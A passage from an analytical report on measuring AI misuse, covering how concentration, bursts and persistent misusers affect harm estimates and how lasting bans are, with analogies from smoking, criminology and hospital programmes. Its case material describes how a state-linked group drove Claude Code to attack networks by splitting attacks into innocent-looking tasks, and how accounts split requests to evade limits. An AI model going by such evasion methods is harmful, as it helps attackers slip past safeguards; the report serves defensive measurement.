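If harm is proportional to the square of a person's yearly count, the curvature is 2 and the formula is exact, so the average harm is the squared mean plus the variance. The next table uses a mean of 10 acts per user per year and the values of k that the model of misuse counts gave for different windows. Its last two columns also assume negative binomial counts, or Poisson counts if everyone has the same rate.

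| Assumption about the yearly counts | Average squared count | Users with 50 or more acts | Users with at least one act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, constant rates | 110 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| One-year k (1.14) | 198 | 0.6% | 93% |
| One-week k (0.36) | 392 | 3.9% | 70% |

In this model, the middle row is correct for a year. An analyst who knew only the average and assumed equal rates would estimate 110 and miss almost half the harm. An analyst who measured k in one week and applied it to the whole year would estimate 392, about twice the true figure, and would overstate the number of people who reach the 50-act threshold about sixfold. Correcting for concentration can therefore make an estimate worse if concentration is measured over the wrong window.

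The right window is the period over which acts combine to do harm. If harm depends on the square of each person's weekly count, the two imagined services do equal harm, because their weekly tables are identical. If it depends on the square of the yearly count, the fixed service does 52 times as much harm as the rotating one.

Nobody appears to have measured such a curve for AI misuse, and the square is only a convenient example. A real curve may bend upwards at first and then flatten. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can produce large gains with fewer exchanges than were collected by the campaigns Anthropic disrupted, so the last few million exchanges in those campaigns may have added much less than the first few million.

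### Harm that grows more slowly than the count

When each further act adds less harm than the one before, concentrating the same number of acts in fewer people lowers the total harm. Smoking is a well-measured example. Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues (2018) combined the results of 141 studies in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke*. Men who smoked one cigarette a day had about 46% of the extra risk of coronary heart disease that men who smoked 20 had. Twenty men who each smoke one a day would therefore have about nine times as much extra risk between them as one man who smokes 20. Estimates of the 46% figure ranged from 24% to 56% in the middle half of the studies, and even 24% is far above the 5% expected if risk rose in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked.

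Lung cancer risk, by contrast, rises roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked, so the total risk would be about the same whether one man or twenty smoked them. How well a per-user average reflects harm can therefore depend on which harm is being measured, even when the acts are identical.

In the extreme case, where only a person's first act does harm, the rotating service causes 5,200 units of harm in a year and the fixed service causes 100. An analyst who applied the one-week k to a year would estimate that 70% of users do harm, when the true share is 93% (last column of the table above). This underestimate is the opposite of the error for squared counts.

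The harm from some misuse probably diminishes in this way. If a user obtains ten nearly identical sexualised images of one person, the tenth probably adds less harm than the first, while ten images of ten people harm ten victims. For this type of misuse, an analyst may learn more from counting victims than from counting users. Failed attempts can inflate the count further. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more tries.

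### When the worst cases are not the busiest

So far, every act has followed the same curve, but one person's ten acts may do far more harm than another's thousand. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published attempt to score the severity of misuse account by account. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample was not random. They found 13,873 uses of 482 techniques, and the median account had used 16 techniques.

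Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Intent, technical skill, other intelligence about the user and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and the risk of the interface used |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

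The researchers added the parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. The total measures how worrying a case is and does not estimate harm in any unit, so an account that scores 80 need not do twice as much damage as one that scores 40.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27). In a straight-line fit, it would explain about 7% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

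The clearest example is GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the software the group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With little human direction, the software let the model scan networks, break into them, steal passwords and keys, and use them to reach other systems.

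But a count of techniques doesn't show how often an attacker acted, because an attacker can use one technique once or a thousand times. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and made thousands of requests at its peak, with several operations a second. It was therefore unusual in volume, though not in breadth, and a simple count of requests might well have singled it out. Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific", but they do not publish the number of requests per account. They also left out users who had done too little to leave a detailed record, which could have weakened the correlation.

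A count of forbidden requests could also have missed much of the campaign, because the group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. If each request is judged separately, an operation like this one may add few or no misuse acts to the count.

Three of Anthropic's cases make it implausible that the number of messages could rank cases by danger. Its September report describes a network of deceptive dating apps whose operator used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, to at least 25,000 people. Another user spent about an hour with Claude drafting a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A third exchanged thousands of messages about making bird flu better adapted to mammals, but Anthropic judged that the model had given only limited help. Both biology projects could have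 had legitimate uses, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how severity and volume are related in general.

If severity is unrelated to volume, the calculation at the start of the section still works, as long as the analyst uses the average harm per act. That average can be hard to estimate. Suppose that 1,000 misusers commit ten acts each. 999 of them do one unit of harm per act, and the other does 10,000 units per act. The total is 109,990 units, and one person causes 91% of it. An analyst who investigates 100 misusers at random has a 90% chance of missing that person, and would then estimate a total of 10,000 units, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

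If misusers who act more often also do more harm per act, the calculation underestimates harm, even when the analyst knows the average harm per act across misusers exactly. The underestimate per misuser equals the covariance between the number of acts and the harm per act. If the misusers whose acts are most harmful act rarely to avoid attention, the covariance is negative and the calculation overestimates harm.

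### A growing user base

Total harm can rise while the per-user average falls if the number of users grows fast enough. Suppose a service grows from 1 million to 2.5 million weekly users while its average falls from 0.001 to 0.0006 acts of misuse per user per week. The average has fallen by 40%, but the weekly total has risen from 1,000 acts to 1,500. Hackshaw and colleagues note the same pattern in smoking, which has become less common in several countries while population growth has increased the number of smokers worldwide.

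The average can fall even when no misuser changes their behavior. If the fixed service gains another million users who never misuse it, its per-user average halves, even though the original 100 people still commit 1,000 acts a week. A provider that reported only the average might appear to have halved misuse. The average is still useful for judging how likely a typical user is to misuse the service, but the number of potential victims depends on the total number of acts.

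A rise in measured risk can also mislead. Guru and colleagues studied selected accounts that Anthropic had already banned, and found that the share with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Because the sample includes only these accounts, this change cannot show whether the number of dangerous users rose, or by how much. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

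### Error bars when a few people dominate

Even when the average is the right quantity, an estimate of it may be much less certain than it looks. The usual error bars for a count assume that events are independent. If a few people account for many of the events, the estimate can change a great deal depending on whether the sample includes one of those people.

Glynn and Buring show the effect with hospital admissions in two small towns in Maine. Admissions averaged 0.20 per person in one town and 0.28 in the other. If admissions were independent, the difference of 0.08 would have a standard error of 0.053. Using the actual variation between people raises the standard error by 35%, to 0.072.

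Misuse is probably far more concentrated than hospital admissions. If an analyst follows a random sample of 10,000 users for a year on each imagined service, the expected count is 520 acts in both cases. Treating the acts as independent would give a standard error of about 23, but the true standard error is about 72 on the rotating service and about 520 on the fixed one. The sample from the fixed service contains one misuser on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none, in which case the analyst records no misuse.

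Longer observation reduces the error only up to a point. If the model of misuse counts describes a service and the analyst follows n users, the standard error as a fraction of the average is

√[(1/(mT) + 1/k(T))/n],

where mT is again the mean count in the window. With 1,000 users, 2 acts per user every 30 days and the borrowed values of κ, k0 and τ, it falls from 5.3% over a month to 3.0% over a year. It can never fall below 2.2%, however long the study lasts, because the sample may contain too many or too few persistent misusers. Only following more people would reduce that part of the error.

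A provider with complete logs has no sampling error in its past totals, but it faces the same problem when it uses them to judge whether the underlying rate has changed. In the Grok study, nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 confirmed cases. If cases were independent, the total would have a standard error of about 39. If users are independent but each user's cases occur together, the standard error is at least 115. A fall of 100 cases in the next period would look significant by the first calculation but not by the second.

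Distillation is even more concentrated. Anthropic gives totals for five companies' campaigns, and Alibaba's accounts for about 80% of the exchanges, although the totals cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. If Anthropic had missed Alibaba's campaign, it would have counted only about a fifth as many exchanges.

Calculating the error from the variation between users rather than between acts removes much of the problem, but it requires a large sample. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, suggest a minimum of 355 × s² users in each group, where s is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For a year's counts, the rule gives about 67,000 users on the rotating service and about 3.5 million on the fixed service, which is more than three times the fixed service's total number of users.

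Web companies can reduce the skewness by capping extreme values. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, capped revenue at $10 per user per week, the skewness fell from about 18 to 5, and experiments of the same size could detect smaller changes. But capping misuse counts would hide the people who may matter most. Capping each person's yearly count at ten would leave the rotating service's total at 52,000 acts but cut the fixed service's from 52,000 to 1,000.

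## Does removing the most active people lower the total for long?

Banning the few people who commit most of the misuse on a service can reduce it, but how long the reduction lasts depends on whether those people would have continued. Suppose the two imagined services have identical tables for one week, and each provider bans the 100 people who committed all of that week's 1,000 acts. Misuse on the fixed service stops for good. On the rotating service, another 100 people commit 1,000 acts the following week, and the ban prevents nothing that year. Providers have other reasons to ban misusers, so they can also use the totals after a ban to test whether the same people would have persisted.

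### Forecasting the effect of a ban

For a service between these extremes, the straight-line forecast of a later count from an earlier one gives an estimate. Suppose users commit an average of 5 acts a month, the borrowed values of κ, k0 and τ apply, and the most active fifth of users committed 56% of this month's acts, the same share as the top fifth of misusers in the Grok study. Those users averaged 14 acts each, 9 more than the overall average.

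For next month, B is 0.59, so the forecast for these users is 5 + 0.59 × 9 = 10.3 acts each. They make up a fifth of all users, so banning them removes 0.2 × 10.3 = 2.06 of the 5 acts expected per user, or 41% of the total. For month seven, B is only 0.20, so the forecast is 6.8 acts each and the ban removes 27% of that month's total.

| Source of the variation between users | Fall in month 2 | Fall in month 3 | Fall in month 7 |
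|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent differences only | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Both, with the values above | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Bursts only, with τ = 30 days | 38% | 27% | 20% |

Most of the 27% reduction comes from the service having a fifth fewer users. Banning a random fifth would cut misuse in month seven by 20%, and if there are only bursts, banning the most active fifth does no better. With both kinds of variation, choosing the most active users therefore adds only about 7 percentage points by month seven.

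Providers normally ban a much smaller share of their users, so nearly all of the lasting effect must come from choosing the right people. The nine most active misusers in the Grok study were among about 20,000 people who asked for an image. Removing nine of the 20,000 at random would have made almost no difference.

The 56% is an input from real data, but the model would produce a more uneven spread. If monthly counts followed a negative binomial distribution with these values, the top fifth would commit about 70% of the acts. Banning them would then cut the total by about 50% in the next month and 30% in month seven.

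### Why misuse rises again

Banning the most active users leaves people who were mostly in a quiet spell. In the example with 56%, the remaining users averaged 2.75 acts in the month before the ban. As some of them enter active spells, the forecast average rises to 3.7 acts in the next month and about 4.6 in month seven. Total misuse falls to 59% of its old level and then climbs to 73%, an increase of almost a quarter. This increase occurs without new users joining or banned users returning, although an analyst who saw only the totals might suspect both.

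The pattern resembles the epidemic wave that Tkachenko and colleagues described, which subsides while the most socially active people are immune and returns as other people become more active. But preventing an infection also prevents the infections it would have caused, while in the model of misuse counts, misuse does not spread between people. An epidemic also keeps removing active people while it lasts, whereas a single wave of bans removes them only once.

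A provider could repeat the bans every month and keep catching people in active spells. Misuse would stay lower, but the number of banned users would grow. On the rotating service, a provider that waited for each weekly table before acting would ban 5,200 people in a year and prevent no misuse during that year.

### Longer sentences for the most active offenders

Criminologists had a similar debate about prison in the 1980s. They use "incapacitation" to mean preventing crimes simply by keeping the offender locked up. *Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982), a RAND Corporation report, proposed long sentences for the most active offenders and short ones for the rest.

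Their evidence came from a survey of about 2,200 men in prisons and jails in California, Michigan and Texas. Half of the robbers reported fewer than 5 robberies a year, but a tenth reported more than 87. Half of the burglars reported fewer than 6 burglaries a year, and a tenth more than 230.

A standard formula shows why this made selective sentencing attractive. If offenders commit crimes at a constant rate whenever they are free, the share of crime that remains under a given sentencing policy is

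1/(1 + crimes per year × expected years in prison per crime).

Greenwood and Abrahamse gave the example of offenders who commit 10 crimes a year. Each crime carries a 3% chance of arrest and conviction, and half of those convicted go to prison, for two years on average. The expected time in prison is 0.03 years per crime, so imprisonment prevents about 23% of their crimes. For offenders who commit 50 crimes a year, the same policy would prevent 60%.

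The researchers identified high-rate offenders using seven yes-or-no criteria on matters such as drug use, employment and convictions before the age of 16. They estimated that California could cut robberies by up to 20% without holding more prisoners if robbers who met at least four criteria served eight years and other robbers served one year in jail.

In *The Rand Inmate Survey*, Visher (1986) reanalysed the data and could not reproduce the 20%. The published figures implied a fall of only about 13%, and lower estimates of the robbers' crime rates hardly changed this. The result also depended heavily on where the policy applied. In Michigan, few robbers met four criteria, and most were already serving long sentences. The policy would have released many robbers early. This would have nearly halved the number in prison but raised the robbery rate by a third.

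The original calculation also assumed that robbers would otherwise have kept robbing throughout their eight years in prison, but other researchers had estimated that the average robber had at most about seven years of robbery left. Allowing for the length of criminal careers reduced the estimated benefit in California to between 5% and 10%.

The seven questions often misidentified high-rate offenders, even when checked against past crimes. Only 45% of the people classed as high-rate had reported high rates in the survey. That comparison used crimes from before arrest, so it did not test whether the questions could predict future rates.

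### Yearly rates from active spells

The survey could also have overstated how many crimes the most active men committed. It covered the one to two years before each man's arrest and counted only the months when he was free. A man who reported more than ten burglaries had to say how many months he had been committing them and how often he usually did. For example, two burglaries a day on four days a week for ten months comes to 344. If he had been free for 16 months, his yearly rate was 258.

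This method works if a man's rate is steady or if he can average it in his head. But another RAND analysis found that some men committed crimes in "spurts". Suppose a man commits 10 robberies a month during one three-month spell every two years. His long-run rate is 15 a year, but extrapolating from the spell gives 120 a year. An eight-year sentence would seem to prevent 960 robberies, when it would prevent 120.

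Visher found that men who had been free for less time had higher yearly rates. Among burglars free for less than seven months, 28% had a rate of at least 100 a year, compared with 8% of those free for at least 19 months. For robbers, the figures were 13% and 6%. Men who had recently been in prison may well have been more active, but part of the gap comes from how the rate is calculated. One robbery in six months is a rate of two a year, so a man who had been free only briefly could hardly have a lower rate unless he had committed no robberies.

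Horney and Marshall (1991) measured the variation in offending rates directly in *Measuring Lambda Through Self-Reports*, by interviewing 403 recently convicted men with a detailed calendar. Each man who had frequently committed a particular crime identified the months in which his rate had been zero, low, medium or high, and gave his own numbers for those levels. Burglary rates varied most from month to month, while drug dealing was steadier. If the men had given their busiest months as typical, RAND's method would have overstated their yearly rates by 2% to 120%, depending on the crime. But their rates in the three months before arrest were not consistently higher than in the rest of the period, and for some crimes they were lower.

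The 120% error comes from a simulation, and a direct test showed no clear sign of it. For *An Experimental Comparison of Two Self-Report Methods for Measuring Lambda*, Horney and Marshall interviewed 700 men entering prison in Nebraska. They randomly assigned half to answer RAND's questions and half to answer month by month. Yearly rates did not differ significantly between the two methods for any type of crime.

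But the experiment could easily have missed a large error among the most active burglars, because each group contained only about 15 men who had committed more than ten burglaries. Among these men, the median rate was 155 burglaries a year with RAND's questions and 48 with the monthly calendar. For theft, however, the average was higher with the calendar.

The comparison also covered only the last two years or less before each man's arrest. The result suggests that most men could estimate their average recent rates reasonably well, but it cannot show whether that period was typical of the following eight years. So a yearly rate can be accurate for the past and still greatly overstate how much crime a long sentence will prevent.

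Averages across offenders can also mislead, because a few extremely active men raise them. Asked RAND's questions, men in Nebraska who had committed any crimes other than drug dealing reported an average of 181 such crimes a year, but the median was about 4. One forecast had used a similar average from RAND's survey to predict that imprisoning 1,000 more offenders would prevent 187,000 serious crimes. It could be right only if the extra prisoners included a proportionate share of the extremely active men, and if those men would have kept offending at the same rates had they been free.

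### How long do patients stay in the high-cost group?

Hospitals have much better records of who comes back. In the United States, about 5% of people account for half of health spending each year, which has encouraged programmes aimed at the heaviest users. *For Many Patients Who Use Large Amounts Of Health Care Services* (Johnson, Rinehart and colleagues, 2015) followed such patients at Denver Health, a public health system in Colorado. Patients qualified if they had been in hospital at least three times in the previous 12 months, or twice if they also had a serious mental illness.

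About 3% of adult patients met this definition at any given time, and they accounted for 30% of charges. The researchers followed the 1,682 people who qualified on 1 May 2011.

| Time since 1 May 2011 | Still in the high-use group | Average charges in the preceding year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,682 | $113,522 |
| One year | 472 (28%) | $63,434 |
| Two years | 240 (14%) | $47,017 |

The group's size barely changed, averaging 1,650 people, because newcomers replaced those who left. After one year, about seven in ten members were new. Over the two years, 4,774 people belonged to the group at some point, but only 93 of the original members qualified every month.

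If total charges stayed level, patients who accounted for 30% of them in the first year would have accounted for about 17% in the second and 12% in the third. A programme that eliminated all of this group's future costs would therefore have saved much less than would be expected from its past costs. Not all of the fall in charges reflects recovery, because the averages do not correct for the 212 original patients who died within two years or for people who moved to other hospitals.

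The 12-month definition also makes spells look longer than they are. A patient with three hospital stays in April could remain in the group until the following spring without returning to hospital. The one-year figure avoids this problem because the two 12-month periods no longer overlap.

Members of the original group were still about nine times as likely as the average adult patient to qualify a year later, and nearly five times as likely after two years. The Incidental Economist's *Persistence and super-utilization* reports on a wider group, the top 10% of spenders in a year, of whom at least one in three were high spenders again in any of the next five years. Staying in the top 10% is easier than staying in the top 3%, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

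The reason for heavy use sometimes predicted later use better than the amount did. Johnson and colleagues divided the patients into six types. Average spending fell by 28% to 60% in the following year for four of the types, but not for people with terminal cancer or those who relied on emergency dialysis. A similar approach to misuse might distinguish someone who runs a fraud business from someone angry with a former partner, even if both have made 20 forbidden requests this month.

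### The hotspotting trial

A programme in Camden, New Jersey, became famous for hotspotting, which means finding heavy hospital users and helping them after they go home. The early evidence included a comparison of 36 patients' spending before and after they joined. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested the programme by randomly assigning 800 patients to it or to usual care.

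Every patient was in hospital at enrolment and had already been in hospital at least once in the previous six months. They also had at least two chronic conditions and other difficulties, such as homelessness or a lack of social support. Nurses, social workers and health workers helped the treatment group to see doctors, manage medicines and apply for benefits. Each treated patient received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls.

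In the six months after leaving hospital, 62.3% of the treatment group and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the treatment group, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points lower to 7.6 points higher.

After enrolment, the share of people admitted fell by 38 percentage points in the treatment group and by just as much in the control group, which did not receive the programme. Both falls came from the entry rule, which meant that everyone had been admitted in the six months before enrolment, so the share started at 100% and could only stay there or fall. A before-and-after comparison of the treatment group alone would have made the programme look responsible for the fall.

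The patients had also enrolled when their hospital use was at a peak. They averaged 0.74 admissions in the period from 12 to 7 months before enrolment and 1.75 in the six months just before it. Selecting them at that peak exaggerated their long-run use, but their later readmission rate was still extremely high compared with the average for adults in Camden, which was less than 0.1 admissions in six months.

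The trial does not settle whether the programme helped anyone. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023), Yang, Wiest and colleagues reanalysed the data and found fewer readmissions among people who participated more. Several of the researchers worked for the organisation that ran the programme. More importantly, people who can keep appointments may be healthier or have more stable lives, so this finding is weaker evidence than the random comparison.

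In a later trial, the *Hotspotters Project*, researchers plan to observe groups of patients for two to eight months before treating them. They expect use of care to fall during this wait, and observing that fall should help them separate it from the effect of treatment.

### What would show that bans on AI services work?

The hospital programme offered people help instead of removing them, so its failure does not suggest that bans fail. A ban does stop misuse through the banned account. The trial is relevant because it is easy to make the same mistake when estimating how much misuse a ban prevented.

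To measure how bans affect total misuse, a provider would need to count misuse by all users, including those it didn't ban, for several months afterward, with the same rules and detection methods throughout. The number of accounts banned is a poor measure of this effect. Adding up those accounts' past acts doesn't measure it either, because some of their owners would have stopped anyway.

A fall in the total would still be ambiguous if the provider acted when misuse was at a peak. X restricted Grok's image generation in January 2026, after misuse surged around New Year. Some users would probably have lost interest anyway, so comparing the weeks before and after would overstate how much the restrictions reduced misuse.

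For less serious misuse, a provider could randomly delay some bans by a few weeks and compare the accounts' behaviour during the delay. This would show how much misuse a ban prevents in its first weeks, but a longer comparison would mean tolerating more misuse. For dangerous accounts, even a short delay could be unacceptable.

An easier check is to use old logs to identify the most active misusers in one month and calculate their share of all misuse in each of the next six months. If they committed 56% of the acts in the first month and 27% six months later, banning them at the start would have removed about 27% of that later month's misuse. This calculation leaves out any deterrent effect and assumes that banned people would not return under new accounts. It also requires a period in which the provider banned few people, because misusers who disappear from the logs after a ban look like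 people whose bursts ended naturally.

### The value of a short-lived fall

Bans can be worthwhile even if most misusers would soon have stopped. In the earlier example, the forecast is that each banned user would otherwise have committed about 46 acts of misuse over the next six months. That is still a lot, though it is little more than half of the 84 acts that simple extrapolation predicts.

When misuse comes in bursts, acting quickly matters more than identifying who will come back. Suppose the provider of the rotating service bans each misuser after the second act instead of waiting for the weekly table. This prevents eight of every ten acts, so weekly misuse falls from 1,000 acts to 200 for as long as the provider does it. None of the banned people would have misused the service again that year after their week, so the entire benefit comes from stopping them partway through it.

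A temporary suspension might then reduce misuse nearly as much as a permanent ban. If the correlation time is 30 days, only about 5% of the gap between a person's current and persistent rates remains after 90 days. A three-month suspension would outlast most bursts and burden an otherwise harmless user much less than a ban would. But this assumes that people's circumstances keep changing while they are suspended, and someone with an unfinished project may resume it when the suspension ends.

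Bans may also deter other people, although the evidence from research on crime is mixed. Greenwood and Abrahamse reviewed earlier research and reported that places where offenders were more likely to be convicted or imprisoned tended to have less crime, and that longer sentences had a much weaker association with crime rates. They cautioned that the causes were unclear, because high crime can overload the courts and make punishment less likely. If the pattern reflected deterrence and also held for AI services, a high chance of a short suspension would deter more misuse than a small chance of a permanent ban.

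Finally, investigating an account before banning it can reveal methods that other people are using. For example, the study of accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse recorded which attack techniques the account owners used. A provider that uses such evidence to improve its safeguards can reduce misuse by people it has never identified, including those who have not yet become active.

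## Where does the division into two time-scales fail?

Most of the theory that epidemiologists built on this division does not apply to misuse. Infection usually leaves people immune for a while, but someone who gets a chatbot to write one phishing email can come back for another the next day. The immunity factor and the herd immunity threshold therefore have no equivalent in misuse. A ban removes people, but the provider chooses whom to ban, and banned users may return under another name.

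Misuse also has no equivalent of the generation interval, which Tkachenko and colleagues used to decide which changes in social activity were too brief to matter. People do share jailbreaks, but someone can misuse AI without picking it up from anyone else. The shortest burst worth measuring depends instead on how quickly acts combine to do harm.

Only the description of changing rates carries over, and the balance between persistent and short-run variation may differ. In their work on transient suppression, Tkachenko and colleagues expected short-run variation to be much stronger than persistent variation. But nearly everyone has some social contact, while most people may never try to misuse an AI system. Suppose that 99% of users never do, and that the borrowed values (κ = 2, k0 = 0.4 and τ = 30 days) describe the other 1%. Across all users, 1/κ is then 149 instead of 0.5, and 1/k0 is 250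 instead of 2.5. Persistent differences contribute 37% of the variation at any moment instead of 17%, and they outweigh bursts in any window longer than about 54 days instead of 266. This assumes that the 99% would never misuse the system, but in a one-year record, someone who does so once a decade usually looks the same as someone who never does.

### Bursts of every length

In the model of misuse counts, bursts fade over one correlation time and persistent differences last indefinitely. Tkachenko and colleagues called their single correlation time a simplification, because real social activity changes on many time-scales at once. If bursts of misuse can last an hour, a week, a season or several years, no practical window will average them all out.

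The evidence comes from activities other than AI misuse. Barabási reported in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005) that the gaps between one person's emails had no typical length. A gap of one to ten minutes was about as likely as one of ten to a hundred minutes. He attributed this to people doing the most urgent task on their list first, which leaves unimportant tasks waiting for a long time. In a simulation, a list of only two tasks produced very uneven waiting times.

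Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, proposed that ordinary routines caused the heavy tails in email timing. In their model, people start email sessions at times that follow a daily and weekly rhythm, then send several messages in quick succession. The researchers tested the model on 83 days of records from 394 accounts at a European university. Their test rejected it for only one account, compared with 344 for the kind of distribution Barabási had described. A follow-up, *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (2009), found that artificial data from the model also reproduced the correlations in real email records.

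If misuse followed the same pattern, a window of a few weeks would average out most of the bursts. But 83 days of email are too few to show changes that take a year, and longer records of other activity contain slow changes. Rybski, Buldyrev and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling laws of human interaction activity*, studied messages on two social websites. One had over 80,000 members and 63 days of data, and the other had almost 30,000 members and 492 days. Among active members, busy and quiet spells persisted on every time-scale up to the length of the record. This persistence disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times of the messages, so it was not just a result of some members sending more messages than others.

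They summarised the effect with an exponent, H. The typical fluctuation in a person's count over a window of length T grows as T^H, so the burst term in the formula for 1/k shrinks as T^(2H−2). With a single correlation time, H is 0.5 once the window is long, and the burst term shrinks in proportion to 1/T. A higher H makes it shrink more slowly.

| H | Where it applies | Longer window needed to halve the burst term | Longer window needed to cut it to a tenth |
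|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Model with one correlation time | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | Most active members of the first website | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.9 | Most active members of the second website | 32 times | 100,000 times |

With an H of 0.9, an analyst who started with one month of data would need almost three years of data to halve the burst term and more than 8,000 years to cut it to a tenth. The value of 0.9 is uncertain because few members were that active. But *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) reports an equally slow decline in correlation for one of Wikipedia's most active editors, who had made about 1.1 million edits.

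People who do something rarely are harder to study. On the first website, members who sent fewer than ten messages had an H of about 0.5, possibly because their records contained too little information. Many misusers would have equally short records, so long bursts might go undetected.

Karsai and Jo also describe models in which a person's current rate depends on their past average. In one version, the rate halves whenever the person's history becomes four times as long. If someone's rate is 10 acts a month at the end of the first month, it will be 5 a month after four months and 2.5 after sixteen. The rate keeps falling toward zero, so the person has no persistent rate to estimate.

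The communication studies mentioned earlier did find a limit to bursts, with activity returning to a long-term average within days to months. One of them, *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* (2011), also found that bursts had no typical number of events. Both findings can be true if bursts vary widely up to some maximum length. The division would then work for windows much longer than that maximum. Nobody appears to have looked for such a maximum in misuse.

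When misuse doesn't divide into two time-scales, an analyst who assumes a single correlation time will overstate persistence. Suppose that no differences between users are permanent, but that the covariance between monthly counts is inversely proportional to the square root of the time between them. If it is 1 for adjacent months, it is 0.71 for months two apart and 0.58 for months three apart. An analyst using the four-month method from earlier in the report would estimate a correlation time of about 37 days and attribute 47% of the covariance between adjacent months to persistent misusers. That estimate implies a covariance that never falls below 0.47, but the true covariance would be 0.29 for months a year apart and 0.09 for months ten years apart.

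The analyst can still measure the covariance at whatever interval matters for a decision. If a provider wants to know how much of this month's concentration will remain in a year, it can compare counts from two months a year apart to see how much remained in the past. This comparison does not show that the remaining differences are permanent.

### Many users at once

The model also assumes that users' bursts are independent. If they are, some users become less active as others become more active, so the total for a large service stays fairly steady. A shared shock breaks the independence assumption by sending many users into a burst at once.

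The surge in sexualised images from Grok around New Year 2026 is the clearest example. On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it produced in the previous nine days.

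Not all of the images involved misuse. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 that about 65% were sexualised, using a broader definition that included men and children. Neither estimate measures how many people requested the images.

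The number of images fell considerably after X limited image generation to paying users. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from 53% in its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) to below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's separate app and website could still produce more explicit images than X allowed, so some of the misuse may have moved out of public view.

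Projecting from the nine days of the surge would give about 180 million images a year, while projecting from the previous nine days would give about 13 million. Data from more users would not have helped, because the surge affected many of them at once. In the earlier example with 2 acts per user per month, independent bursts and chance would make the monthly total for a million users vary by only about 0.2%. If a shared influence also changed everyone's rate by a typical 20% from month to month, the total would vary by about 20%, however many users the service had.

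An analyst can still measure persistence among users during a surge if the surge multiplies everyone's rate of misuse by the same factor. A 14-fold rise makes both the mean in the surge window and the covariance with a later window 14 times as large, so dividing the covariance by the product of the two windows' means cancels the rise. If the surge attracts people who had never misused the service, the analyst should follow them separately from those who were already misusing it. Estimating how often surges happen requires a record that contains several surges.

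A sudden rise in the total can come from a few clients rather than a crowd. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's AI models and found that a few of the largest clients caused most of the unpredictable bursts, while most clients behaved steadily. Many accounts that become active together may also belong to one operator. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) saw many users of one model become active at about the same time, and suggested that related accounts might have been splitting requests between them to get around the platform's limits.

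### Rates that change before anyone can measure them

A persistent rate is a useful forecast only if conditions stay similar, and AI services change too quickly for that. Nixon and colleagues studied 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts thousands of AI models, between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily requests rose until late summer and autumn, then fell. The DeepSeek models that dominated at first lost ground to newer ones, and the typical answer shrank from a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text) to fewer than a hundred. A single window in the earlier model needed eight years, and on a platform like this one, hardly any of the original conditions would still hold after that long.

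Replacing a model can make persistent misusers look as if they had bursts of misuse, if the change affects some people differently from others. Suppose 100 people each try to get ten forbidden answers a month throughout the year. Half of them know a jailbreak that works only on the model available until the end of June, and the other half know one that works only on its replacement. An analyst who counts only the answers people obtained will find a different set of misusers in the second half of the year, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Counting attempts as well as successes avoids this error.

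Misusers can also switch models quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers to train its own model when Anthropic released a new Claude model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. Separate records for each model would show one burst ending and another beginning, even though both were part of the same campaign.

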